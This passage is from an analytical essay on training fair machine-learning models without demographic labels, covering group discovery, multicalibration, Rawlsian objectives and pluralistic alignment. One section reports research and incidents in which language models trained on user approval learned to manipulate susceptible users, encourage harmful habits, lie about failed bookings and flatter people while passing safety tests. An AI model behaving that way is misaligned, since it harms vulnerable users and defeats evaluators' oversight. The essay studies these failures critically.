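| None (ordinary training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Second attribute and label | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Whether shortcut and label agree | 77.2% | 4.0 points |
| Shortcut and label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
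| Shortcut and label, with noise in half the annotations | 74.1% | 5.6 points |
| Shortcut, label and second attribute | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

EIIL tries to split the data by whether the shortcut and the label agree. In the X-ray data, the smaller group would contain 5% of patients of one sex and 20% of the other, so it matches neither sex. Yet this kind of split raised the lowest accuracy by almost seven points, while groups based on the second attribute didn't raise it.

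The evidence that the wrong groups do active harm is less clear. The one-point drop in the table is smaller than the variation between training runs, and random groups did just as badly. But when Alloula and colleagues measured overall performance across all four training methods, training with groups based on the second attribute did worse than ordinary training in 10 of 16 experiments. In the worst case, AUC fell by 0.14.

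Their explanation is that a method can only change the weights of the groups it has. If the groups are the two sexes, the pacemaker agrees with the diagnosis for between 80% and 95% of the weighted data, whatever the weights. The shortcut therefore always works well. Groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis allow the method to reduce the agreement to 50%. Alloula and colleagues measure how close reweighting can bring the training data to the test data, in which all eight combinations of label, shortcut and second attribute are equally common. If $p_j$ is the weighted share of combination $j$, the divergence is

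$$\mathrm{KL}=\sum_{j=1}^{8}\frac{1}{8}\ln\frac{1/8}{p_j}$$

(The two distributions are in the opposite order in the paper, but this formula reproduces its figures.) The divergence is 0.527 for the original training data, and the best reweighting by the second attribute leaves it at 0.527. Using groups based on shortcut and label lowers it to 0.113, and adding the second attribute to those groups lowers it to zero.

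Groupings with a lower divergence performed better, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But nearly every grouping has a divergence of either 0.527 or about 0.11, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between groupings that capture the shortcut and those that don't. Calculating the divergence requires knowing the shortcut and the make-up of the test data. The researchers knew both because they had built them.

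The same difficulty arose in choosing settings for JTT. On CivilComments, its AUC was 0.831 when Alloula and colleagues chose the settings using groups based on shortcut and label, but 0.786 when they used groups based on the second attribute. Ordinary training had an AUC of 0.805. Alloula and colleagues still recommend auditing a model on the groups one wants to protect, even if other groups are better for training it.

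### A guarantee that depends on the match

Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, try to bound what a developer loses by using discovered groups instead of demographic ones. Their method divides people into $K$ groups and trains a separate classifier $h_k$ for each. Ideally, a group's own classifier should be at least as accurate for its members as a shared classifier $h_0$ or any other group's classifier. If $R_k(h)$ is the error rate of classifier $h$ in group $k$, the partition's score is

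$$F=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big\{\big[R_k(h_0)-R_k(h_k)\big]+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[R_k(h_j)-R_k(h_k)\big]\Big\}$$

Their theorem compares the best scores for the two partitions:

$$F_{\text{demographic}}-F_{\text{discovered}}\ \le\ 3\,\max_k\ \mathrm{disc}(P_k,P_k^*)$$

Here $P_k$ is the distribution of people in discovered group $k$, and $P_k^*$ is the distribution in the corresponding demographic group. The discrepancy measures how much the rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between the two groups, taking the largest difference for any pair of classifiers. If one pair disagrees about 30% of people in the discovered group and 10% in the demographic group, the discrepancy is at least 0.2, so the bound is at least 0.6.

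Without demographic data, nobody can calculate this discrepancy, which could be anything from 0 to 1. With two groups, the scores can't differ by more than 1.5, so the bound rules nothing out once the discrepancy reaches 0.5. Even a small discrepancy makes the bound too loose to be useful. On the Adult income data, the method was 83.4% accurate with discovered groups and 80.7% with a split by race. The bound could rule out a loss of three points only if the discrepancy were 0.01 or less, which would require an almost perfect match.

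The theorem also appears to be wrong as stated, because one line of the proof subtracts a quantity that it should add. The following example meets its conditions but breaks the bound. There are 400 people and only two available classifiers, A and B:

| Group of 200 people | Both right | Both wrong | Only A right | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic group 1 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Demographic group 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
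| Discovered group 1 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Discovered group 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Using A for the first demographic group and B for the second labels 350 people correctly, while the discovered groups allow at most 250. The bound wrongly implies that nothing is lost, because A and B disagree about half of every group and the discrepancy is therefore zero. With two groups, the bound holds if some available classifier labels everybody correctly, but that is rare with data about people.

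Even a valid bound would not protect demographic groups, because it applies to average error within the discovered groups. Suppose a discovered group of 100 people includes 10 from a minority. If the group's new classifier is right about 12 more of the other 90 people but 2 fewer of the 10, accuracy rises by 10 percentage points for the whole group and falls by 20 for the minority.

Cai and colleagues learned two groups from US data on repeat arrests. One had a higher share of non-white men under 45, and the other a higher share of non-white women aged 25 to 45. Splitting people by hand along these lines gave 62.5% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for a split by race and 64.7% for the learned groups, so these demographic traits account for little of the learned groups' advantage.

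### People who are missing from the data

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users who all ask the same number of questions. It answers 90% of questions correctly for 900 of them, but only 20% for the other 100, who write in Somali. Its overall accuracy is 83%. If the Somali speakers stop using it, accuracy rises to 90% although the model hasn't changed, and an algorithm can't identify them as a group because they are no longer in the data.

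People can also keep using a model while their unmet needs disappear from the data. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) notes that a model can improve its score in live tests by leading users to submit prompts it handles well, for instance by suggesting easier follow-up tasks. Someone who learns not to ask about immigration law then looks, in the data, like a satisfied user with simple questions.

Researchers' own rules also exclude people. The Dutch clustering left out every student without a risk score. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which examines the conversations of 19 chatbot users with signs of delusion, excluded logs that weren't in English.

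### Groups that are too small

In the Dutch audit, no cluster could have fewer than 5,000 students. Suppose a cluster of 30,000 students includes 2,000 refugees, and a rule rates all of the refugees high risk but only 20% of the others. The cluster's overall rate is about 25%, which looks unremarkable, and the minimum size would prevent the algorithm from putting the refugees in a cluster of their own.

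Cai and colleagues set no minimum, but their algorithm tended to put most people in one group, so they added a penalty for unequal sizes. If the penalty divides 10,000 people into equal halves, a minority of 100 can't make up more than 2% of either half. Their guarantee that a partition's score on the training data will carry over to new people also depends on $\underline{n}$, the size of the smallest group:

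$$\Pr\big(|F-\hat F|\le\varepsilon\big)\ \ge\ 1-2K(K+1)\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2\underline{n}/9}$$

With two groups, the smaller one must have about 2,470 people to give 95% confidence that the measured score $\hat F$ is within 0.1 of the true score. One of the paper's datasets, on credit in Germany, has 1,000 people in total. Finding a small group also doesn't ensure that it is served well, since MaxMin-RLHF served small minorities poorly even when the researchers supplied the groups.

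### Labels and rewards that hide the error

Loss measures disagreement with the recorded label, so a model that repeats a biased label looks accurate. Suppose 100 applicants from an ethnic minority could all do a job, but managers recorded 60 of them as unsuitable and a hiring model reproduces those records. The model's measured error rate for the minority is 0%, but its true error rate is 60%. If its measured error rate for everyone else is 10%, an error-based search will pick its worst group from everyone else.

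If the model improves, the search harms the minority. A model that rated all 100 of them suitable would have a measured error rate of 60% for them, so the search would find them. Giving them more weight would then train the model to reject 60 of them again.

Reward models can hide poorly served users in the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of how it trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, describes a model that answered Hindi prompts in English. The reward model favoured these English answers, so a search for low reward could easily have missed the affected users. The developers collected failures from live traffic and extra comparisons to correct the reward model. On a difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%.

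Low reward can also point to the wrong conversations. In the same project, longer conversations got systematically lower scores. When the developers looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with the lowest average scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. A method that groups responses by reward, such as group-invariant RLHF, could likewise treat long conversations as a badly served group.

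### Users who reward harmful answers

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 980 approve of 70% of its responsible answers. The other 20 approve of only 10% of responsible answers but 90% of answers that encourage a harmful habit. If approval is the reward, a search for low-reward users would find the 20, but the way to raise their reward is to give them harmful answers. After training does that, their approval rate is 90%, the highest of any users, and the search no longer flags them. Overall approval rises from 68.8% to 70.4%.

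Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this outcome in a simulation. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal. Some users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and these users approved when it encouraged them. The other users seemed independent and gave more sensible ratings.

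Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could give opposite advice to two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits. The result also held when the descriptions didn't reveal that the susceptible users were gullible. Training without group labels had therefore taught the model to recognise a vulnerable group, but it treated that group worse.

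An ordinary audit would probably have missed the harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement with users) were no different from before training. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the behaviour but made the model look safer on the tests. Williams and colleagues also removed conversations that another model judged harmful, which often helped. In a travel-booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

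The simulation probably made susceptible users easier to recognise than they would be in practice, because their descriptions followed a common pattern. It also can't show how many real people would give such ratings. Williams and colleagues didn't test real users. They say doing so would have been very costly and might have raised ethical issues.

### Evidence from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), most of its tests had looked good, and the few users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably contributed to this behaviour,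 together with other changes. OpenAI didn't say whether vulnerable users had received worse answers than others.

Meta has trained a model on heart reactions, which users leave on about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counted every message without a heart as a negative example, whether the person disliked it or never leaves hearts. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them, or about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The training had the most effect in conversations where emotionally vulnerable people may be common, though these results don't show that users came to harm.

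*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that users reward potentially harmful answers. The researchers used automated classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and about one in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, approval was above average when the chatbot risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

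Approval was also above average when people appeared to have adopted false beliefs. It was well below average, often because of regret, when they had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments in ways that didn't fit their own values. People therefore seem to give lower ratings for harm only when they recognise it. The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different answer.

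Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, such as ones that make a moral decision for the user. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 responses did not substantially change the share of such replies. Standard reward models may therefore be less risky than raw user ratings, but this one did little to prevent disempowering replies.

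Harmful validation may appeal to more than a small group. In experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers higher and trusted the sycophantic model more. If most people respond this way, harmful validation will raise ratings generally, and no group will stand out. Meta's developers decided against training directly on predicted thumbs-up ratings, partly because people often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common.

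None of these studies tested whether a model trained on real ratings treats susceptible people worse than others. Such a test would need a way to identify people at risk without relying on their ratings. *DelusionEval* (2026) could include the 18 people it studied only because they had come forward to report delusional spirals, in which a chatbot and its user reinforce false beliefs over many messages. The researchers built 677 test cases from these people's chat transcripts and found that current chatbots still behave in ways associated with such spirals.

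## Does a discovered group that fits no recognised category deserve protection?

No anti-discrimination law names people who live near their parents, but the Dutch scoring rule made such students likelier targets of a fraud check. Testing a discovered group against recognised groups takes for granted that the recognised ones are those that matter. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about this, and their positions lead to different verdicts on groups such as these:

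- bank customers who repaid their loans but whom a clerk recorded as defaulters
- students who live near their parents
- raters who seldom call a comment toxic
- raters who prefer chatbot answers that insult immigrants

### Groups with a social standing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts from the simplest definition, which is putting somebody at a disadvantage because of a trait. Under this definition, the trait could be anything, even living in a county with an "s" in its name. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, uses a narrower concept, group discrimination, which requires the trait to be membership of a socially salient group. A group is socially salient if belonging to it affects how people treat each other in many parts of life, as with sex, race and religion but not eye colour. According to Holroyd's list of his conditions, the discriminator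 must also, because of that membership, treat the person worse than someone outside the group.

The moral case for this restriction is based on harm. One landlord who turns somebody away does limited damage, but if employers, landlords and police officers all treat the same people worse, each act hurts someone who is already badly off, and together these acts keep the group badly off. A trait usually has to be widely noticed to produce such a pattern, so widely noticed traits deserve special attention.

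Algorithms make it easier to harm a group that nobody has noticed. If every lender bought the same credit score, and the score depended on how fast people scroll through a web page, lenders could all refuse slow scrollers without anyone recognising them as a group. Lawmakers have already protected one group that lacked a social identity. US law bars employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, although people genetically predisposed to an illness were never a traditionally stigmatised group.

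A defender of social salience can reply that an act may be wrong without being discrimination. The legal philosopher Sophia Moreau argues this about a government that denies basic goods to a random set of people. The government fails to treat them as equals, but it doesn't discriminate against them in the legal sense. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the position much weaker, because social salience then determines only which groups discrimination law should cover and leaves open who else has a claim. Lippert-Rasmussen himself concludes that the main accounts of why discrimination is wrong explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain the standard cases.

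Courts can be stricter than philosophers about which groups deserve protection. The EU's Court of Justice has refused to add obesity or long-term sickness to the protected grounds in employment law, and it refused to treat the combination of age and sexual orientation as a separate category. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the European Convention on Human Rights has a more open list of grounds, which ends with "other status".

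### Groups that only an algorithm recognises

Wachter argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that the law should cover groups that algorithms create. Some of these groups, such as dog owners or video gamers, are easy to understand but have no legal protection. Others depend on pixels or clicking patterns and have no name. Such groups already affect people's lives. Some Dutch insurers charge more for flats with certain number and letter combinations in their address, such as 4A, and job applicants who applied through the Chrome browser have done better.

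Wachter accepts that these groups fail the usual tests for protection. They have no history of oppression and attract no stigma, they may exist only briefly, and their members often don't know that they belong. Her argument starts from the purpose of the law instead:

1. Anti-discrimination law protects access to goods such as education, work, credit and housing, so that people can pursue their own goals.
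2. To pursue goals, people have to be able to plan. This requires decision criteria that are stable, transparent, ethically acceptable and plausibly connected to the decision.
3. Algorithmic groups often rest on criteria that people can't discover, understand or influence.
4. For the person affected, such a criterion is as fixed as age or ethnicity. Wachter calls this artificial immutability.
5. Decisions based on these groups therefore do the same harm that the law exists to prevent.

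She gives five sources of artificial immutability. A system may be opaque, or its operator may explain it too vaguely, for example by saying that online behaviour counts but not which behaviour is good. The criteria may change as the system learns. They may depend on involuntary reactions, such as eye movements in a video interview. They may also match no concept that people have. More transparency wouldn't always help, because knowing that a camera tracks your eyes doesn't let you control how they move.

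Lack of control is a weak basis for a claim of discrimination. The law protects religion even though people can change it. Conversely, applicants can't control a coin toss, but an employer who uses one to choose between two candidates doesn't seem to discriminate against the loser. If a bank rejects people for scrolling slowly, fast scrollers can't plan around the rule either, so it is unclear why slow scrollers in particular should have a claim.

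Wachter would presumably answer that everyone has the claim. She wants the law to look at whether people have control over the criteria, and she connects her theory to earlier work on a "right to reasonable inferences". This makes the position more convincing, but the claim then depends little on the group. A person whom a bank rejects for a senseless reason can object whether or not the algorithm put anyone else in the same cluster.

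### The worst-off, whoever they are

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) treats a model's accuracy as a resource that training distributes among users. It applies the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. The principle doesn't depend on who the worst-off are, so a developer could follow it without demographic data.

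Rawls also thought that such an arrangement would be stable, because minorities would have reason to support it. Hashimoto and colleagues translate this into whether users stay. If $\lambda_k$ is the number of users in group $k$, $R_k$ their average loss, $\nu$ the share who stay at a given loss and $b_k$ the number of newcomers, then

$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join a service every month, and the share of each group that leaves each month equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, while one with a 50% error rate settles at 2,000. The smaller group then supplies only a sixth of the data, so ordinary training gives it even less weight. In one simulation, two groups started with equal size and similar accuracy, and after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared from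 the data.

Their remedy resembles CVaR DRO. It minimises the worst average loss over all reweighted versions $Q$ of the data $P$ that stay within a certain distance:

$$\max_k R_k(\theta)\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\ D_{\chi^2}(Q\|P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)],\qquad r=\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha_{\min}}-1\Big)^2$$

The chi-squared divergence $D_{\chi^2}$ measures how much the data are reweighted, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share of the data that any group may have. The limit $r$ is large enough for $Q$ to put all its weight on any one group, so no group's average loss can exceed the right-hand side.

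Hashimoto and colleagues tested their new method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowd workers retyped the tweets and rated the system. With the new method, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of workers who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Ratings for the other tweets fell slightly. But the researchers chose which tweets each worker typed, so the groups were based on the dialect of the tweets rather than the workers' own backgrounds.

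Critics of Rawls have long complained that the difference principle is too cautious. Suppose one model scores 0.50 for a group of 1% and 0.90 for everyone else, and another scores 0.51 and 0.60. The principle selects the second model, which lowers the score by 0.30 for 99% of users to raise it by 0.01 for the rest. In *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, Cousins (2024) describes the principle as a game in which you design a world and an opponent then chooses your place in it. Limiting the opponent's power gives less cautious rules. If the opponent could put you in the small group with a probability of at most 20%, your worst-case expected score would be 0.82 under the first model and 0.58 under the second, so you would choose the first.

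That answers the complaint about caution, but a more basic problem is that a group's training loss doesn't measure its welfare. Hashimoto and colleagues saw a harmless example, in which workers seemed to value help with slang more than the training loss reflected. They also concede that unusual or corrupted examples with high loss can easily resemble a minority. They consider the method unsuitable for loans, criminal justice or admissions, partly because the minorities it implicitly protects may differ from the demographic groups that have historically faced bias. Rawls himself compared people's shares of what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, which training loss doesn't measure.

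Some versions depart even further from Rawls's principle. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* describes achieving Rawlsian fairness by minimising the variance of the groups' utilities. If two groups could have utilities of either 0.5 each or 0.6 and 0.9, minimising the variance means choosing 0.5 each, which is worse for both groups.

### People who share values

Work on pluralistic alignment, which tries to make language models reflect human disagreement, suggests representing groups that share values, because convictions matter more than social standing or error. A model's answers on contested questions favour some convictions over others. People with similar backgrounds often disagree, so a developer who consults every demographic group can still miss a view.

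It is less clear what representation requires. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. Under Overton pluralism, an answer covers all three views. Under steerable pluralism, the model follows whichever view or priority a user specifies. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

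Some values are vile, and a model that copied the distribution of opinion would repeat a racist view as often as people hold it. Defenders of pluralism can reply that describing a view differs from acting on it, and that Overton pluralism includes only views that people have supported or judged defensible. These replies help, but somebody still has to decide which views are defensible, because a cluster of ratings doesn't show which ones are.

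An inferred group may also not match any identifiable population. Wu and Bodhwani surveyed 70 works in and around this field, and 29 named both an aim and a human population whose actual judgments could test that aim. Groups based on inferred preferences counted only if researchers had tied them to such a population. None of the 29 tried to cover the range of views within a country or a demographic subgroup.

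### How the positions judge the four groups

| Does the group have a claim? | Social standing | Lack of control | Worst-off | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with wrong records | No | Yes, if they can't find or correct the error | Yes, if they fare worst | No |
| Students living near their parents | Only through overlap with a protected group | Yes, if they can't plan around the rule | Yes, if they fare worst | No |
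| Lenient raters | No | Only if their ratings cost them something, such as work | Yes, if the model serves them worst | Only if leniency reflects their convictions |
| Raters who prefer insults | Not because of this preference | Only if their ratings cost them something | Yes, if the model serves them worst | Yes, as a real value group |

The customers with wrong records have a strong claim to correct ones. But an algorithm that gave their recorded defaults extra weight would learn to reject similar people who repay. So if a group deserves protection, that doesn't necessarily mean training should give its examples more weight.

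In the students' case, social standing helps an auditor decide where to look first, but it would be a poor basis for deciding who should get their money back. Most students in the heavily flagged cluster had no non-European background, and the rule had treated them badly too. The Dutch ministry cancelled the fines for everyone the risk-based selection had affected. That decision fits the positions of Wachter and of Hashimoto and colleagues better than it fits a rule limited to recognised groups.

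Leaving out the lenient raters silences a view only if they think people should tolerate rude comments, and their ratings alone can't show that.

The raters who prefer insults are the hardest case for the worst-off rule. Suppose most raters value respectful answers at 0.9 and insulting ones at 0.3, while this group values them at 0.2 and 0.8. If the model has to choose one style, the rule selects insults, because the lowest value is then 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the model can mix the two, the rule makes it insult immigrants in 58% of its answers. These results hold however small the group is. Adding immigrants as a third group, who value respectful answers at 0.9 and insulting ones at 0, only reduces the share of insulting answers in the mix to 47%.

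A developer could avoid this by excluding preferences for harming others before applying the rule. That seems right, but it means that high error, low reward or shared values alone cannot justify serving a group. Someone also has to examine what its members want and whom that would affect.

### Guarantees for every group in a large class

Researchers can avoid betting on one partition by requiring a model to do well on a large collection of overlapping groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two such requirements. Let $p_i^*$ be person $i$'s true chance of some outcome, such as repaying a loan, and $x_i$ the model's prediction. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the collection of groups. Multiaccuracy requires the average prediction to be nearly right in each of them:

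$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim S}\,[x_i-p_i^*]\,\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}$$

Multicalibration also requires each predicted value to mean the same thing in every group:

$$\Big|\,v-\mathbb{E}\,[p_i^*\mid i\in S,\ x_i=v]\,\Big|\le\alpha\quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C}\text{ and every value } v$$

The full definition allows exceptions for up to a share $\alpha$ of each group.

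Suppose a bank has 200 applicants from an ethnic minority. The 100 with steady jobs each have a 90% chance of repaying, and the other 100 each have a 30% chance. The collection contains the minority as a whole and these two halves, and $\alpha$ is 5 percentage points.

| Predictions for those with steady jobs | Predictions for the others | Multiaccurate? | Multicalibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | No | No |
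| 80% for a random half, 100% for the rest | 30% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 30% | Yes | Yes |

The predictions in the first row are right on average for the minority, so they would pass an audit by ethnicity alone. But they underrate applicants with steady jobs by 30 points. In the second row, the averages are right for all three groups, but the applicants with a prediction of 80% have a 90% chance of repaying.

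A simple algorithm achieves multiaccuracy. It starts by predicting 50% for everybody and looks for a group in $\mathcal{C}$ whose average prediction is off by more than $\alpha$. It then shifts the predictions for everyone in that group by the size of the error and searches again. Every correction brings the predictions closer to the true chances, so the process must end. If the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the population and the averages are known exactly, the algorithm makes at most $1/(4\alpha^2\gamma)$ corrections, however many groups there are. When $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 5%, that limit is 2,000. The version for multicalibration works similarly but also divides each group by predicted value.

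The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, there are 77,520 ways to specify the values of four of them. With 40 attributes there are about 1.46 million, almost 19 times as many, but the logarithm is only 26% larger. Computation is a harder problem than data, because the algorithm may have to check every group in turn.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that multicalibration can be achieved with a mean squared error at most $6\alpha$ above that of the best model in a chosen comparison set. This guarantee is weak at $\alpha=0.05$, because it allows an extra error of 0.3, while predicting 50% for everybody never gives an error above 0.25. A more reassuring result is that corrections that substantially change a model's predictions make them more accurate.

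### Somebody still chooses the class

No useful model can meet these requirements for every possible group. Of the 100 applicants without steady jobs, about 30 will repay. An auditor could later point to them as a group that the model underrated, but nobody could have identified them in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore limit $\mathcal{C}$ to groups above a minimum size that a simple enough rule can pick out from the available data. Lahoti and colleagues limit their adversary for a similar reason.

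A person has to choose the attributes, the maximum complexity of the rules and the minimum group size. For the Dutch students, a class of groups based on education, age and distance from home would include vocational students who live near their parents, but not students with a non-European background, because no combination of those three features identifies them. A developer could add data on origins, but would first have to think of it and have a legal basis for using it.

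The class can reduce disagreement about which groups matter, because a developer can include ethnic groups, groups defined by both ethnicity and age, and groups that no law mentions, without ranking them. But the guarantee covers only errors that arise in learning from the data. If past discrimination lowered a minority's incomes, an accurate model will still predict that its members are less likely to repay. If managers' records understate how well members of the minority work, multicalibration to those records will preserve the bias.

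 It offers more help against errors in other people's records. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, show how badly ordinary training can spread such errors. Suppose a very simple model has to predict the same label for everybody, and 5,001 of 10,000 training labels are positive. Changing two of them reverses the prediction for all 10,000 people. Hu and colleagues prove that a suitably modified multiaccuracy algorithm prevents this. If $p$ is the model trained on the original data and $p'$ the model trained on corrupted data, then with high probability, for every group $C$ in the class,

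$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p(x)-p'(x))\,\mathbf{1}[x\in C]\big]\Big|\ \le\ \frac{\text{net change in positive labels in } C}{n}+\frac{\text{records added to or removed from } C}{n}+\varepsilon$$

Suppose $C$ contains 1,000 of the 10,000 people, and a clerk wrongly marks 20 people in $C$ and 300 outside it as defaulters. The average prediction for $C$ can then shift by at most 2 percentage points plus ten times the allowance $\varepsilon$. The allowance is multiplied by ten because $C$ is a tenth of the population. The 300 errors outside $C$ don't affect the limit. But the errors inside $C$ remain, and the allowance makes the guarantee weak for small groups. If a group is 1% of the population, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows its average prediction to change by any amount.

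### Groupwise guarantees for preferences

Multicalibration concerns predictions that can be checked against later outcomes. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, prove a related result for people's choices between responses. A developer fixes one prompt with $m$ possible responses and names groups in advance, which may overlap. Each user compares two responses. The algorithm, GLHF, uses these comparisons to learn how often to give each response to users with each combination of group memberships.

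The main theorem compares this policy with every fixed mix of responses that the developer allows. With high probability, no such mix beats the policy by more than $\varepsilon_k$ in any group $k$, where the margin is the chance of winning a comparison minus the chance of losing it:

$$\varepsilon_k=8\sqrt{\frac{RH}{n_k}}+\frac{8RH}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the expected number of comparisons from the group. If the algorithm chooses comparisons based on what it has learned so far, $R=m-1$. The term $H$ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of groups, so naming more groups increases it only slightly.

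But the guarantee needs a lot of data. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, a group with a tenth of users and 10,000 comparisons gets a margin of about 0.45 under the constraint used in the paper's experiments, so a rival mix could still win 73% of comparisons. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take nearly 200,000 comparisons from that group.

To say anything about how well off people are, Brodkey and colleagues assume that each user values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta(u_a-u_b)})$. A larger $\beta$ means that choices follow these values more reliably. They measure distortion, which is the average value that the best fixed mix would give a group, divided by what the policy gives it. With unlimited data, distortion in every named group is at most

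$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

This is 1.08 at $\beta=1$ and 2.07 at $\beta=4$, so in the second case a group might get less than half of what it could have had. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee more in the worst case, because a comparison reveals little about how strongly somebody prefers a response.

The guarantee is much stronger for groups whose members want the same thing. Suppose that at $\beta=4$ the best fixed mix gives a group an average of 0.70, only 0.05 below what members would get if each received their favourite response. The policy then gives the group at least 0.646 with unlimited data, compared with a worst-case figure of 0.337. This is a practical reason to look for groups with shared preferences, whatever their demographics. But GLHF doesn't discover these groups, and it needs each user's group memberships both during training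 and when it responds.

Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups were everyone and five overlapping groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. The researchers chose these by judgment after looking at a separate sample of the ratings. Average distortion in the worst group was 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for one mix that no other mix beats across the whole population. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. In a second test, with ratings from a language model playing different personas, the figures were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning.

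These values belong only to the people who receive the responses. If a developer made the raters who prefer insults into a group, GLHF would learn to give them insulting responses as far as its constraints allowed. Immigrants would count in the calculation only as users, and what the model told other people about them wouldn't affect it.
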